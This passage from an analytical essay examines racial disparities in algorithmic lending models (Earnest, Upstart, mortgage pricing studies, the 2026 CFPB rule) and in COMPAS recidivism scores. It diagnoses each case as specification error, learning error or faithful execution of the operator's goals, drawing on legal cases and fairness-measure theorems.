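The lender may not know that B is worse. If the models were equally good, default rates in two separate samples of 10,000 loans would still differ by at least 0.1 percentage points about three times in four by chance. The lender would need around 370,000 loans under each model to establish a difference that small. A lender that cites the extra defaults to justify keeping A is relying on a difference it probably can't measure.

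A US court may require a company to adopt a less discriminatory alternative. But Black and colleagues note that no settled rule defines how well the alternative must perform, and a dispute over a model used by the lender Upstart left the question open. They also recommend looking for alternatives at every stage of building a model, since the best one may predict a different target or use different data. Investigators can use applicants' race only to compare finished models, which may raise fewer legal problems than also using it to train them.

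### Whether a tolerated disparity is intended

A lender that knows about B but keeps A foresees the disparity and tolerates it. People disagree about whether that makes the disparity intentional. US courts faced the same problem long before lenders used machine learning.

Helen Feeney worked for the state of Massachusetts for 12 years and passed several exams for better jobs. In 1971 she got the second-highest score for a post with the Board of Dental Examiners, but the state ranked her sixth, behind five male veterans. State law ranked every veteran who passed the exam above all applicants without a veterans' preference, and few women were veterans. A lower court struck down the law, reasoning that its effect on women was too inevitable to be unintended. *Discriminatory Impact and Intent Under the Equal Protection Clause* (Weinzweig, 1983) calls Feeney's suit the first sex discrimination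 case under that clause to depend directly on the impact of a neutral law.

The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law by seven votes to two in *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979). The majority accepted that legislators must have known that most veterans were men. But it held that the law had a discriminatory purpose only if legislators chose it at least partly "because of" its harm to women, and not merely "in spite of" it. Inevitable harm can support an inference about purpose, but the majority called such an inference "a working tool, not a synonym for proof". The law's history was evidence against a discriminatory purpose. The preference began in 1884 as a tiebreaker for Civil War veterans, and the later law covered women who had served. It also disadvantaged nearly 1.9 million men.

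Justice Thurgood Marshall argued in dissent that wanting to help one group does not rule out wanting to hold back another. Courts can rarely get reliable evidence of what legislators privately intended, he wrote, so he would look at how severe, inevitable and foreseeable the harm was, and at what alternatives were available. Milder preferences existed, since about 41 states added points to veterans' exam scores, usually five or ten. The majority considered a milder preference no more neutral than the absolute one, so the alternatives test matters more under Marshall's approach than under the majority's.

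One way to apply the majority's distinction is to imagine that the disparity disappeared and ask whether the operator would want it back. Massachusetts could have kept its law unchanged if half of all veterans had been women. The lender that keeps model A to save $60,000 would be just as satisfied with a version that saved the same amount and approved both groups equally, so by this standard it does not intend the disparity. The owner who bars Black customers does intend it, because that owner would look for another rule if the current one stopped excluding them.

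The lender's model can still be aligned with the lender. An operator's intended goal includes the limits it would endorse if asked, and showing the lender model B was effectively asking. The lender declined to pay $260 per loan, so the model does what the lender wants at that price. A tolerated disparity can therefore result from faithful execution even if the operator had no discriminatory purpose in the *Feeney* sense.

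*Feeney* interprets the Constitution, which restrains governments, so it would apply to a state's use of a risk score but not directly to a private lender. But a similar distinction may matter for lenders under the CFPB's 2026 rule, which makes intent decisive when a lender's criteria are neutral.

Courts don't apply the distinction consistently. *What is Discriminatory Intent?* (Huq, 2018) finds that the Supreme Court has never given a single definition of discriminatory intent and has taken conflicting approaches to proving it. An earlier version, *Judging Discriminatory Intent* (Huq, 2017), argued that the Court's handling of evidence disadvantages litigants who deserve to win. A refused borrower would have particular trouble, because any memo comparing model A with model B is in the lender's files.

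## Lending: default prediction, school-based variables and written exclusion rules

Borrowers who are refused a loan rarely see how the lender chose its model, but state investigators sometimes do. Massachusetts investigated Earnest Operations, which makes and refinances private student loans. In July 2025 Earnest agreed to pay the state $2.5 million and change how it lends.

The details come from the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, a settlement that takes the place of a lawsuit. Its claims about Earnest's past conduct are allegations that no court ruled on. Earnest denied them and denied breaking any law. The payment is weak evidence of wrongdoing, since companies also settle to avoid the cost and uncertainty of a trial. The state published no approval rates by race, so outsiders cannot tell how large any disparity was.

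Earnest's staff wrote two of the three main disputed practices by hand, although the attorney general's office presented the case as one about AI in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025).

### A rule against applicants without green cards

Until June 30, 2023, Earnest allegedly turned down every applicant who did not have at least a green card, which proves permanent residence. Its software applied this "knockout rule" before people had submitted a full application and before anyone had estimated whether they could repay, so their income did not affect the refusal.

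The surgeon's application never reached the default model, so a better model would not have helped. The optimization test therefore does not apply, and the software did what the rule required. It is unclear why Earnest wanted the rule. A visa can expire long before a loan is repaid, and it is harder to collect from someone who has left the country. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, allows lenders to consider immigration status when it affects their ability to collect. If collection was Earnest's only concern, the flat ban was a crude proxy that probably turned away some good customers, which would make it a specification error. If the company preferred not to lend to these applicants, the ban was faithful execution.

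The state published no record of the rule's purpose. Earnest dropped the rule two years before the settlement, but the state did not report why, so the disclosure test is inconclusive too.

The lending act prohibits discrimination based on national origin but does not list immigration status. The state therefore made a claim about effects, alleging that the rule "created a risk of a disparate outcome" by national origin. A lender can deliberately exclude people for their immigration status and burden people of foreign origin only as a consequence.

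### A college's default rate as an input

Earnest's refinancing model gave each applicant a score, and a higher score meant a better interest rate. Until September 13, 2017, part of the score came from the Cohort Default Rate, which the US Department of Education publishes for each college to show how often its former students default on their loans. According to the state, this input penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white applicants, in both approvals and loan terms.

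Earnest's staff chose the model's variables and weights themselves instead of having the model learn them from data. They hypothesized that the variables would predict default, but the state alleges that the company had no firm procedure for checking whether they did.

The diagnosis depends on that missing check. A college's default rate includes students who dropped out, while people who refinance have usually graduated and found work. The invented figures below compare applicants from two colleges who have the same incomes and debts.

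| | College A | College B |
|---|---|---|
| Published default rate for all the college's borrowers | 12% | 4% |
| Applicants' default rate, if the college reveals nothing more about them | 3% | 3% |
| Applicants' default rate, if the college reveals a little | 5% | 3% |
| Applicants' default rate, if the college reveals a lot | 9% | 3% |

If applicants from both colleges default at 3 percent, penalizing College A is a specification error that drives away good customers. If the rates are 9 percent for College A and 3 percent for the other college, the college helps predict default, and a lender that ignores it will lose money. Kasy would call using it statistical discrimination, and the model would be faithfully executing the lender's goal, even though 91 of every 100 applicants from College A would repay. If the rates are 5 and 3 percent, the college is still a useful predictor, but a scorecard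 that treats College A's applicants as three times as risky gives it too much weight.

Earnest kept refinancing loans after it removed the rate, so it evidently did not need that input. It may still have needed other information about colleges, since its models also used school rank and type of degree at various times.

### Models that copied underwriters

Earnest's written policy required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve any departure from its model's recommendation. In practice, until 2018, individual underwriters (the staff who decide whether to approve a loan) could override the model on both approvals and prices. They had a five-page list of factors to consider but no instructions for weighing them. An underwriter could, for example, give a discount to someone with a job at a top law firm. Applicants with similar finances sometimes got different results, and staff discussed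 individual underwriters' biases in internal messages.

The state alleges that Earnest then designed the model for the new student loans it launched in 2019 at least partly to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions. If so, the model's target was the company's past decisions about applicants rather than whether borrowers had repaid.

Training on many decisions can remove some of their arbitrariness, because one underwriter's generous mood offsets another's strict one. Preferences that underwriters share do not cancel out, and a cutoff can enlarge their effect. Suppose underwriters approved 80 of every 100 applicants from famous colleges and 60 of every 100 applicants with the same finances from other colleges. A model that copies them perfectly will estimate approval probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6. If the lender approves everyone above 0.7, it accepts all of the first group and none of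 the second, so the gap grows from 20 percentage points to 100. A cutoff of 0.5 would remove the gap by accepting everyone in both groups.

More accurate copying would preserve the preference, so this is not a learning error. If Earnest wanted to lend to people who would repay, it had the wrong target, much as the health program did when it predicted costs instead of illness. Earnest had been refinancing student loans since 2015, and those loans had begun to produce a repayment history, which weakens the possible defense that a new product has no such history to learn from.

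### What Earnest had written down

Earnest's written policy required someone to certify to the compliance officer that any new lending criterion followed the company's fair lending policy. The state alleges that the officer never received a written certification and that Earnest failed to test its models for disparate impact.

The policy counts in Earnest's favor on the records test, but an unenforced limit is mostly evidence of what the company wanted on file. Because Earnest allegedly never tested its model for disparities, its managers never had to choose between fixing a known disparity and keeping a model they liked. One partial excuse is that US lenders generally may not ask applicants for their race outside of mortgage lending, so Earnest would have had to estimate it, for instance from surnames and addresses.

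Applicants were also unlikely to discover the problem. The lending act requires a lender to give specific reasons for a refusal, and Earnest's staff chose them from a drop-down menu. At times the menu lacked some education variables that had lowered applicants' scores, and staff picked another reason when the real one was missing.

The settlement bars Earnest from using the Cohort Default Rate or school rank in any model. It also bars Earnest from automatically rejecting applicants without green cards before full underwriting. Earnest must test its models and knockout rules every year, set up a team to oversee its algorithms, and report to the state annually for three years after an initial report. It must also keep an inventory of its models, including their training data, parameters and test results. Kleinberg and colleagues thought records like these would make discrimination easier to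 prove. However, the settlement sets no limit on the size of a disparity, and it leaves the attorney general to decide whether any of the $2.5 million goes to borrowers.

### Does better default prediction narrow the gap?

Earnest's models might have been unusually careless. Three studies of US credit examine whether disparities would remain if lenders predicted default well.

In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) used nearly 10 million mortgages issued from 2009 to 2013 to compare a traditional statistical model of default with a random forest, a machine learning method that averages many decision trees. The random forest predicted default more accurately. It lowered the estimated risk for roughly 65 percent of white and Asian borrowers, but only about half of Black and Hispanic borrowers.

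The researchers attribute this mainly to the method's flexibility, and less to its ability to infer race from other details. Suppose 12 percent of low earners default, 4 percent of middle earners and 2 percent of high earners. A straight line fitted to those three points predicts 11, 6 and 1 percent. A flexible model gets all three right, which makes low earners look riskier and middle earners much safer. A group with many low earners and few middle earners will be worse off under the more accurate model.

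When Fuster and colleagues simulated a credit market, the more accurate model slightly narrowed the racial gap in approvals but widened the gap in interest rates. Better optimization would therefore not remove the disparity and could widen it among people who get loans. This result fits Kasy's view that accurate models can serve lenders while increasing inequality. The simulation does not show that lenders wanted the gap, which partly reflects existing differences in income and wealth.

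In *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) studied the pricing of mortgages that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies, guarantee against default. The guarantee fee depends on a grid of credit scores and loan-to-value ratios. Since the lender bears almost none of the default risk, differences in risk should not lead it to charge different rates to two borrowers in the same cell.

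In a 2019 version of the study, Black and Latino borrowers paid interest rates 0.079 percentage points higher than comparable borrowers on loans to buy a home, and 0.036 points higher on refinancing. The difference on a $300,000 home purchase loan is about $237 a year. That version also found that lenders using algorithms discriminated about 40 percent less than those dealing with customers face to face. The published version instead found similar disparities at both kinds of lender on these loans, although the algorithmic lenders had smaller ones on mortgages insured by the Federal Housing Administration. It put the total cost to minority borrowers at more than $450 million a year.

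Better default prediction cannot close this gap, because differences in default do not explain it. The researchers suggest that lenders charge more where there is less competition or where borrowers are less likely to shop around. A pricing model that identified such borrowers more accurately would earn lenders more and could widen the disparity. This study provides the strongest evidence of the three for faithful execution, though it infers lenders' aims from their prices rather than from their files.

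Blattner and Nelson (2021) reached a different result in *How Costly Is Noise?*, which used credit records of about 50 million people. They found that credit scores were about 5 percent less accurate at predicting default for minority borrowers, mainly because these borrowers' credit files contained less information. A better formula, or one that included race, would have made little difference.

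A thin file can hurt a good borrower even if the scoring formula treats everyone alike. A simple estimate of someone's risk is

λ × (risk suggested by the file) + (1 − λ) × (average risk),

where λ runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the file is more informative. Suppose the average risk is 15 percent, the lender's cutoff is 10 percent, and two applicants' files both suggest a risk of 5 percent. With a thick file and λ = 0.8, the estimate is 7 percent, and the lender approves. With a thin file and λ = 0.4, it is 11 percent, and the lender refuses.

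Blattner and Nelson estimate that making scores equally precise for everyone would roughly halve the disparity in mortgage approvals. Here the lender and the refused borrower both want more precise scores, as the alignment view predicts. But the lender would have to find better data, because further training on the same files would not supply the missing information.

### Upstart and the price of accuracy

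The lending company Upstart also used information about applicants' education. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, submitted hypothetical applications that differed only in the applicant's college. A graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would have paid nearly $3,500 more on a five-year, $30,000 loan than a graduate of New York University. Upstart then agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund to let a law firm, Relman Colfax, monitor its model.

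In November 2021 the monitor, Relman Colfax, reported a significant gap in approval rates between Black and white applicants. It had not adjusted for differences in creditworthiness, and it stressed that the gap alone did not show a violation. Its method still required it to look for a less discriminatory alternative. By September 2022 it had found one that was probably viable, but Upstart had already updated its model, so the comparison was out of date. The monitor could only recommend applying the same methods to the current and later models.

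Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) concluded the project, but the monitor and Upstart still disagreed. According to an account on Upstart's investor website, the company adopted nearly all the monitor's recommendations but rejected its alternative model, saying it would reduce accuracy too much. Upstart proposed its own alternative, which it expected to reduce the approval gap substantially, but the monitor did not validate that claim.

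Upstart did more than most operators by letting outsiders examine its model without a court order, though it acted after public criticism. It later refused to adopt an alternative model, which suggests that it accepted some disparity in return for accuracy. This evidence would be stronger if both sides had agreed on how much accuracy the alternative lost and whether a loss of that size could be due to chance. Upstart also proposed another alternative, so its refusal doesn't mean that it wanted no improvement.

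### How a change in the law changes the diagnosis

The Earnest settlement and the Upstart monitorship both treated unequal effects as a problem even without proof of intent. Federal agencies have since moved away from this approach. In April 2025 a presidential order called for ending disparate-impact liability wherever possible, and the CFPB's revised Regulation B followed a year later.

The CFPB argues that the lending act lacks the language about effects found in other discrimination statutes. The main evidence that the act still covers effects is a 1976 Senate report stating that courts and agencies were free to consider the effects of a lender's practices and to use *Griggs* as a guide. The Federal Reserve relied on that legislative history when it wrote an effects test into the regulation in 1977. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments on its plan to remove the test and adopted the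 plan unchanged.

Four plaintiffs sued in Washington on May 27, 2026, including the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and SolasAI, which sells software for detecting discrimination in models. They did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, according to the law blog Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), and the rule took effect on July 21. The parties must file their briefs by January 12, 2027. According to the blog, the case will probably reach the Supreme Court, whose conservative majority may well side with the agency. The National Urban League's October suit is before a federal court in Massachusetts, according to Rouzer.

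The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, went further. On August 7, 2026, it announced that it would no longer bring disparate-impact claims in any context, according to Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* (2026). It will still bring disparate-treatment claims under the lending act. The FTC also agreed to relax some obligations that earlier settlements had imposed on two car dealers and a person who had worked for a third.

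The FTC mainly argues that businesses can protect themselves from disparate-impact claims only by making decisions based on race. It also objects that almost any policy affects groups differently, and that agencies often infer people's race from their surnames and addresses, with high error rates for minorities. These are serious concerns for a lender that has to test its models without knowing applicants' race. The agency also claims that the theory presumes any difference in outcomes to be unlawful, but the Upstart monitor treated a gap as a reason to look for a better model. The *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims* argues, however, that defenses based on business necessity often give little protection in practice.

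State law still applies, as the FTC acknowledges. California, Massachusetts and New Jersey are among the states whose laws recognize disparate impact in lending, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*. NFHA (2026) reported on September 17 that fourteen state attorneys general had promised in guidance to keep enforcing civil rights protections, including in lending. The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule, arguing that the rule pushes lenders toward the race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

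Massachusetts brought its claims against Earnest under the state's consumer protection law, but some of them relied on the federal lending act as well.

| Earnest's alleged practice | Legal basis in 2025 | Under the CFPB's 2026 reading |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting applicants without green cards | Federal lending act and state law | The federal claim fails without proof that Earnest intended to discriminate by national origin; the state claim remains |
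| Scoring applicants by their college's default rate | Federal lending act and state law | The federal claim fails without proof that Earnest used colleges as a stand-in for race; the state claim remains |
| Training a model to copy arbitrary decisions, without testing it | State law | No direct change |

The change can also affect whether a model is aligned with its operator. Suppose a lender wants as much profit as possible, and its only limit is that it will obey federal law. On July 20, 2026, a profitable model with an unjustified racial disparity violated Regulation B, so the lender had a specification error. A day later, the same model met the lender's limit and did exactly what the lender wanted. A lender that values equal access for its own sake would still have had a specification error on July 21.

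### A diagnosis for each case

The Earnest diagnoses assume that the state's allegations are accurate.

| Case | Most likely diagnosis | Evidence that would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Earnest's green card rule | Faithful execution of a written exclusion; whether the objective was harmful depends on the legal or moral standard | Records showing that Earnest cared only about collecting its loans, which would make the flat ban a specification error |
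| Earnest's use of college default rates | Unresolved: a specification error if the rate did not help predict default, and faithful execution if it did | Default rates for similar applicants from different colleges |
| Earnest's copying of past decisions | Specification error, because past approval was a poor proxy for repayment | Proof that managers wanted to keep the underwriters' preferences |
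| More accurate mortgage default models | Mostly faithful execution, with a disparity that partly predates the model | Evidence that recorded defaults misrepresent some groups' ability to repay |
| Mortgage prices unrelated to default risk | Faithful execution of a profit objective | Pricing records showing that lenders did not know of the disparity and corrected it on finding out |
| Thin credit files | Learning error caused by missing information, if the lender wanted equally accurate scores for each group | Proof that the lender asked only for the lowest average error |
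| Upstart's model | Probably faithful execution, with a disparity the company tolerated for the sake of accuracy | An independent test showing that the monitor's alternative was equally accurate, or that Upstart adopted its own and it worked |

Earnest must now keep the repayment history of every loan it makes, along with the model's inputs and prediction. Those records could show whether its current models predict default equally well for different groups of borrowers, but not how the people it refused would have repaid.

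## Recidivism scores: rearrest as the target and the conflict between fairness measures

Many US courts use software to estimate the risk that a defendant will be arrested again. The most studied example is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), from a company then called Northpointe. A court that releases a defendant learns only whether the police arrested that person again, whereas a lender eventually learns whether its borrowers repaid. Rearrest depends both on what the person did and on whether anyone noticed.

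### What the score is for

Tim Brennan, a statistician, and Dave Wells, who ran a corrections program in Michigan, founded Northpointe in 1989. The company's COMPAS software uses 137 questions, such as whether a parent ever went to prison, which defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records. None is about race. The software turns the answers into scores from 1 to 10, and Northpointe labels 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The company keeps secret how the answers are weighted.

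Corrections departments first used the scores to plan treatment and supervision, and courts adopted them later. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) describes two uses in court. In 2008, instead of building another jail to relieve crowding, the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, began giving judges COMPAS scores to help them decide whom to release before trial. Wisconsin attaches the scores to the reports that judges read before sentencing. Brennan testified in 2013 that he had not designed the software for sentencing and had "wanted to stay away from the courts", though he had softened on this over time.

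Northpointe's documents differ on what the score predicts. Its guide for practitioners refers to a new offense within two years, but its 2009 validation study counted new arrests that led to charges.

### The dispute over Broward County

Angwin and colleagues at ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, obtained the Broward scores from 2013 and 2014 and matched them to later arrests. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains their method. Their main comparison of errors covered 7,214 defendants and treated any medium or high score as a prediction of rearrest within two years.

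| | Black defendants (3,696) | White defendants (2,454) |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate: share flagged among those not rearrested | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate: share not flagged among those rearrested | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value: share rearrested among those flagged | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasized the two error rates. Black defendants who were not rearrested were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to have a medium or high score, and white defendants who were rearrested were much more likely than their Black counterparts to have a low one. Northpointe replied that a medium or high score meant about the same thing for both groups, since roughly six in ten people who received one were rearrested, whatever their race. Other critics of ProPublica checked calibration, which requires that people with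 the same score be rearrested equally often in each group, and found that COMPAS was approximately calibrated.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found that the gap in error rates remained large even when medium scores did not count as flags, as some critics argued they should not. Differences in criminal history did not fully explain this gap. Among people who were not rearrested, the odds of a flag were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants, and 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, prior offenses and the seriousness of the charge.

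According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), ProPublica mistakenly included too many people with a new arrest in its sample. Correcting this lowers the overall two-year rearrest rate from 45.1 to 36.2 percent. It also lowers the share of flagged people who were rearrested, but it barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

### Why both sides could be right

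The two sides chose measures that usually cannot both be equal across groups. Let *p* be a group's base rate, the share of its members who are rearrested. Write PPV for the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates. In a group of *N* people, *pN* are rearrested, and the tool flags (1 − FNR) × *pN* of them. Every correct flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who were not rearrested gives the formula that Chouldechova published:

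FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Suppose that in each of two groups, a tool misses 35 percent of the people who will be rearrested, and 60 percent of the people it flags will be rearrested.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 600 | 600 |
| Rearrested | 300 (50%) | 240 (40%) |
| Correctly flagged | 195 | 156 |
| Flagged in total | 325 | 260 |
| Wrongly flagged | 130 | 104 |
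| Not rearrested | 300 | 360 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 29% |

Group A has more people to flag correctly, so if flags are equally accurate in both groups, it also gets more wrong flags. Because fewer people in Group A are not rearrested, a larger share of them is wrongly flagged. The tool could produce this gap without any information about which group a person belongs to.

By the same arithmetic, the difference in base rates accounts for most of the gap in false positive rates in Broward. Across all defendants, the false negative rate was 37 percent and the positive predictive value was 61 percent. If both groups had those two figures and differed only in their base rates, the false positive rate would be 42 percent for Black defendants and 26 percent for white defendants. That gap is 16 points, compared with the 21 points ProPublica reported.

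The conflict also arises when tools assign probabilities instead of sorting people into two categories. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) considered three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, the average score of people who will be rearrested is the same in each group, and so is the average score of people who won't be. They proved that all three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect, and that all three can hold approximately only if one of those cases is approximately true. The theorem applies to any method of assigning probabilities, including a judge's estimates made without software.

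Kasy showed that the conflicts between fairness measures disappear in the limit of perfect prediction. COMPAS was far from that limit, classifying about 65 percent of the Broward defendants correctly.

### Misaligned with which kind of fairness?

When base rates differ between groups, every imperfect score fails at least one of these standards, so failing one cannot by itself make a score misaligned. Someone has to specify which standard the score was supposed to meet, and that choice affects who is protected.

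Suppose a court jailed every flagged defendant for 12 months and released everyone else, with the same error rates as in Broward. Among defendants who would not have been rearrested, Black defendants would serve an average of 5.4 months and white defendants 2.8 months. The false positive rate is the measure that matters to these defendants. A judge who reads the scores cares instead about whether a 7 means the same risk for every race. If it didn't, the judge would have a reason to take race into account when interpreting it, as Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan point out.

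A court that wanted equal false positive rates would have to either miss more of the people who would be rearrested or let flags be more reliable for one race than the other. Chouldechova calculated that if Broward kept flags equally reliable for both races, lowering the Black false positive rate to the white one would require missing about 70 percent of Black defendants who would be rearrested, up from 28 percent. Letting reliability differ is less drastic. In the example with 600 people per group, if group A also had a false positive rate of 29 percent while still missing 35 percent of those rearrested, about 69 percent of its flags would be correct, compared with 60 percent in group B. A government could move toward equal error rates by setting a higher cutoff for Black defendants, but it would then be treating people differently by race and would probably face a constitutional challenge.

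This conflict is a problem for defining the intended goal to include every limit the operator would endorse if asked. A county official would probably agree that flags should be equally reliable for everyone and that innocent people of every race should face the same chance of being flagged. No available model can meet both standards, so if the intended goal includes both, every model has a specification error and the term no longer distinguishes one model from another. It is more informative to ask which standard the county would give up, though the county may never have considered that before ProPublica published its article.

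The theorem also doesn't justify whatever disparity a model has. It rules out satisfying every fairness standard at once, but a county can still choose among them or look for a more accurate tool that would reduce errors for everyone. Narayanan considers unequal error rates a meaningful warning that the whole decision process may be discriminatory, but thinks no fairness measure should serve as a constraint to satisfy.

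### When the recorded outcome is an arrest

All of these measures treat rearrest as an accurate record of reoffending. Suppose 40 percent of people in each of two groups commit one new offense, but the police arrest 75 percent of the offenders in group C and 50 percent of those in group D. Suppose also that a tool predicts these arrests perfectly.

| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
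| Reoffend | 400 | 400 |
| Rearrested, and therefore flagged | 300 | 200 |
| Errors when rearrest is the standard | 0 | 0 |
| Share of reoffenders the tool misses | 25% | 50% |

An auditor with arrest data would find that the tool passes every test in the dispute over COMPAS, because the tests do not conflict when prediction is perfect. The court would still detain 50 percent more people from group C than from the other group, even though the two groups behave identically. The learned behavior matches the specified objective exactly. If the court's goal is to prevent crime, this is a specification error caused by label bias, the same kind of error as using medical costs to measure illness.

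A less accurate tool would also hurt people in group C who commit no crime, because they resemble neighbors who were arrested.

Chouldechova acknowledged that her results depend on this label. According to the FBI figures she cites, police solved 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes in 2015. Some of the people counted as false positives in Broward may therefore have reoffended without being caught.

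There is good evidence that arrest data exaggerate the risk posed by Black defendants for some offenses. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* cites research from Seattle, where police concentrated on certain areas and so arrested Black people who delivered drugs at higher rates than white people who did the same. But Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) found the opposite pattern for violent crime in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*.

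The study covered nearly 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded from 2007 to 2016, each with one offender and one victim. Police made an arrest in 56 percent of cases with a white offender and 42 percent of cases with a Black offender. The gap was widest for aggravated assault (62 versus 44 percent) and robbery (36 versus 19 percent). It was small for rape and murder.

Most of the difference came from where the crimes happened. In Memphis, Tennessee, 89 percent of recorded simple assault offenders were Black, and 26 percent of these assaults led to an arrest. In and around Nashville, the figures were 57 and 54 percent. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into cases in places with many Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may be less willing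 to help them. The data could not distinguish between these explanations. The data also leave out unreported crimes, and in 2019 victims reported only about two in five violent crimes.

A tool trained on Tennessee's rearrests would therefore tend to underestimate the risk of new assaults by people from Memphis, most of whom are Black. Correcting the label could raise their scores. COMPAS's general score covers violent crimes, drug offenses, and misdemeanors as minor as driving with an expired license, so the biases in its target may partly cancel out. The net effect on Black defendants in Broward is unknown.

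One proposed remedy is to predict convictions instead of rearrests. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts using a national database* describes a model trained this way, so that a wrongful arrest would not count as a new crime. However, this target also leaves out guilty people who escape conviction. It does little about unequal policing, because people the police never catch are not convicted either.

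### How better arrest prediction can make crime prediction worse

As in the health program, adding inputs can make a model trained on a biased label worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* illustrates this with neighborhood as the added input.

Suppose that where people live has no effect on how much crime they commit. Two men have 4 past arrests each. Police catch half of all offenses in one man's neighborhood and a quarter in the other's, so the men probably committed 8 and 16 offenses. Suppose also that people's offending tends to move halfway back toward the average, which is 4 offenses in both neighborhoods.

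| | Heavily policed neighborhood | Lightly policed neighborhood |
|---|---|---|
| Past arrests | 4 | 4 |
| Likely past offenses | 8 | 16 |
| Expected future offenses | 6 | 10 |
| Expected future arrests | 3 | 2.5 |

A model that includes neighborhood will correctly predict more arrests for the man in the heavily policed area and so rank him as the greater risk, even though he is less likely to reoffend, because it took fewer offenses to give him the same record. A model without neighborhood would give both men the same score, which predicts arrests less accurately but crime more accurately.

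The paper's rule is to leave out an input if, with the other inputs held fixed, it correlates with the recorded outcome and the true outcome in opposite directions. This rule holds exactly when the prediction is linear in the added input. Developers can calculate the correlation with arrests, but they have to make an assumption about the correlation with crime because they cannot observe it. When the researchers applied the idea to 25,918 felony arrests in a US county, they had real data on rearrests but had to simulate reoffending, so whether neighborhood belonged in the model depended on how strongly they assumed it affected crime.

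This limits what the optimization test can show. If a disparity grows as a tool gets better at predicting arrests, the tool might be picking up real differences in offending or patterns in policing, and arrest data alone cannot show which.

### What judges do with the scores

A score harms a defendant only if someone acts on it. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing from police and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing warned against using risk scores to decide how harsh a sentence should be or whether to send someone to prison. The judge nevertheless cited Loomis's COMPAS score, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record as reasons for ruling out probation. The judge later said that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score.

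In *State v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It held that judges may consider a COMPAS score but may not make it the determinative factor in deciding whether someone can safely stay in the community. Reports that contain scores must also warn judges that the method is secret, that nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies question whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk. Given only these warnings, judges must guess how much to adjust a score and in which direction. In its notice about the decision, *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, the vendor equivant emphasized that the state could continue using COMPAS to help judges with sentencing.

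In another Wisconsin case, the judge's own account suggests that COMPAS scores added six months to a sentence. Paul Zilly had stolen a lawnmower and some tools, and the prosecutor recommended a year in county jail. Judge James Babler looked at Zilly's scores, called them "about as bad as it could be", and imposed two years in state prison. After Brennan testified about the software's purpose, Babler reduced the sentence to 18 months, which he said was probably what he would have given without COMPAS.

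In Broward, by contrast, the judge who handled most pretrial release hearings told Angwin and colleagues that he had not relied on COMPAS for a couple of years. They found that people with higher scores spent only slightly longer in jail before trial, and poverty could explain even that difference, since poor defendants have more trouble paying bail. The large gap in false positive rates may therefore have caused a much smaller gap in detention.

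Judges can also add a disparity. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white defendants have identical high scores, and judges release 15 of the Black defendants and 30 of the white defendants. The model gave both groups the same scores, so the 15-point difference comes from the judges' decisions. Overrides are a normal part of using these tools, and Wisconsin's corrections department expects its staff to disagree with the score in about 10 percent of cases. Kleinberg and colleagues, in their paper on discrimination and algorithms, note that an operator with proper records can identify each override, so an investigator could count them by race.

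Loomis and Zilly are only two defendants, and judges may not know how much a score influenced them. To measure the average effect of seeing a score, researchers would need to compare similar defendants, some whose judges saw one and some whose judges did not.

### A diagnosis

The unequal error rates in Broward are best diagnosed as faithful execution of the county's objective, which produced a disparity that nobody had considered carefully. The county wanted to release low-risk people from a crowded jail, and it chose COMPAS partly because the software was easy to use and produced simple charts. Researchers at Florida State University evaluated Broward's scores in 2010 and found that they met the only racial standard on record, equal accuracy across races. The researchers did not check whether the types of error differed between groups.

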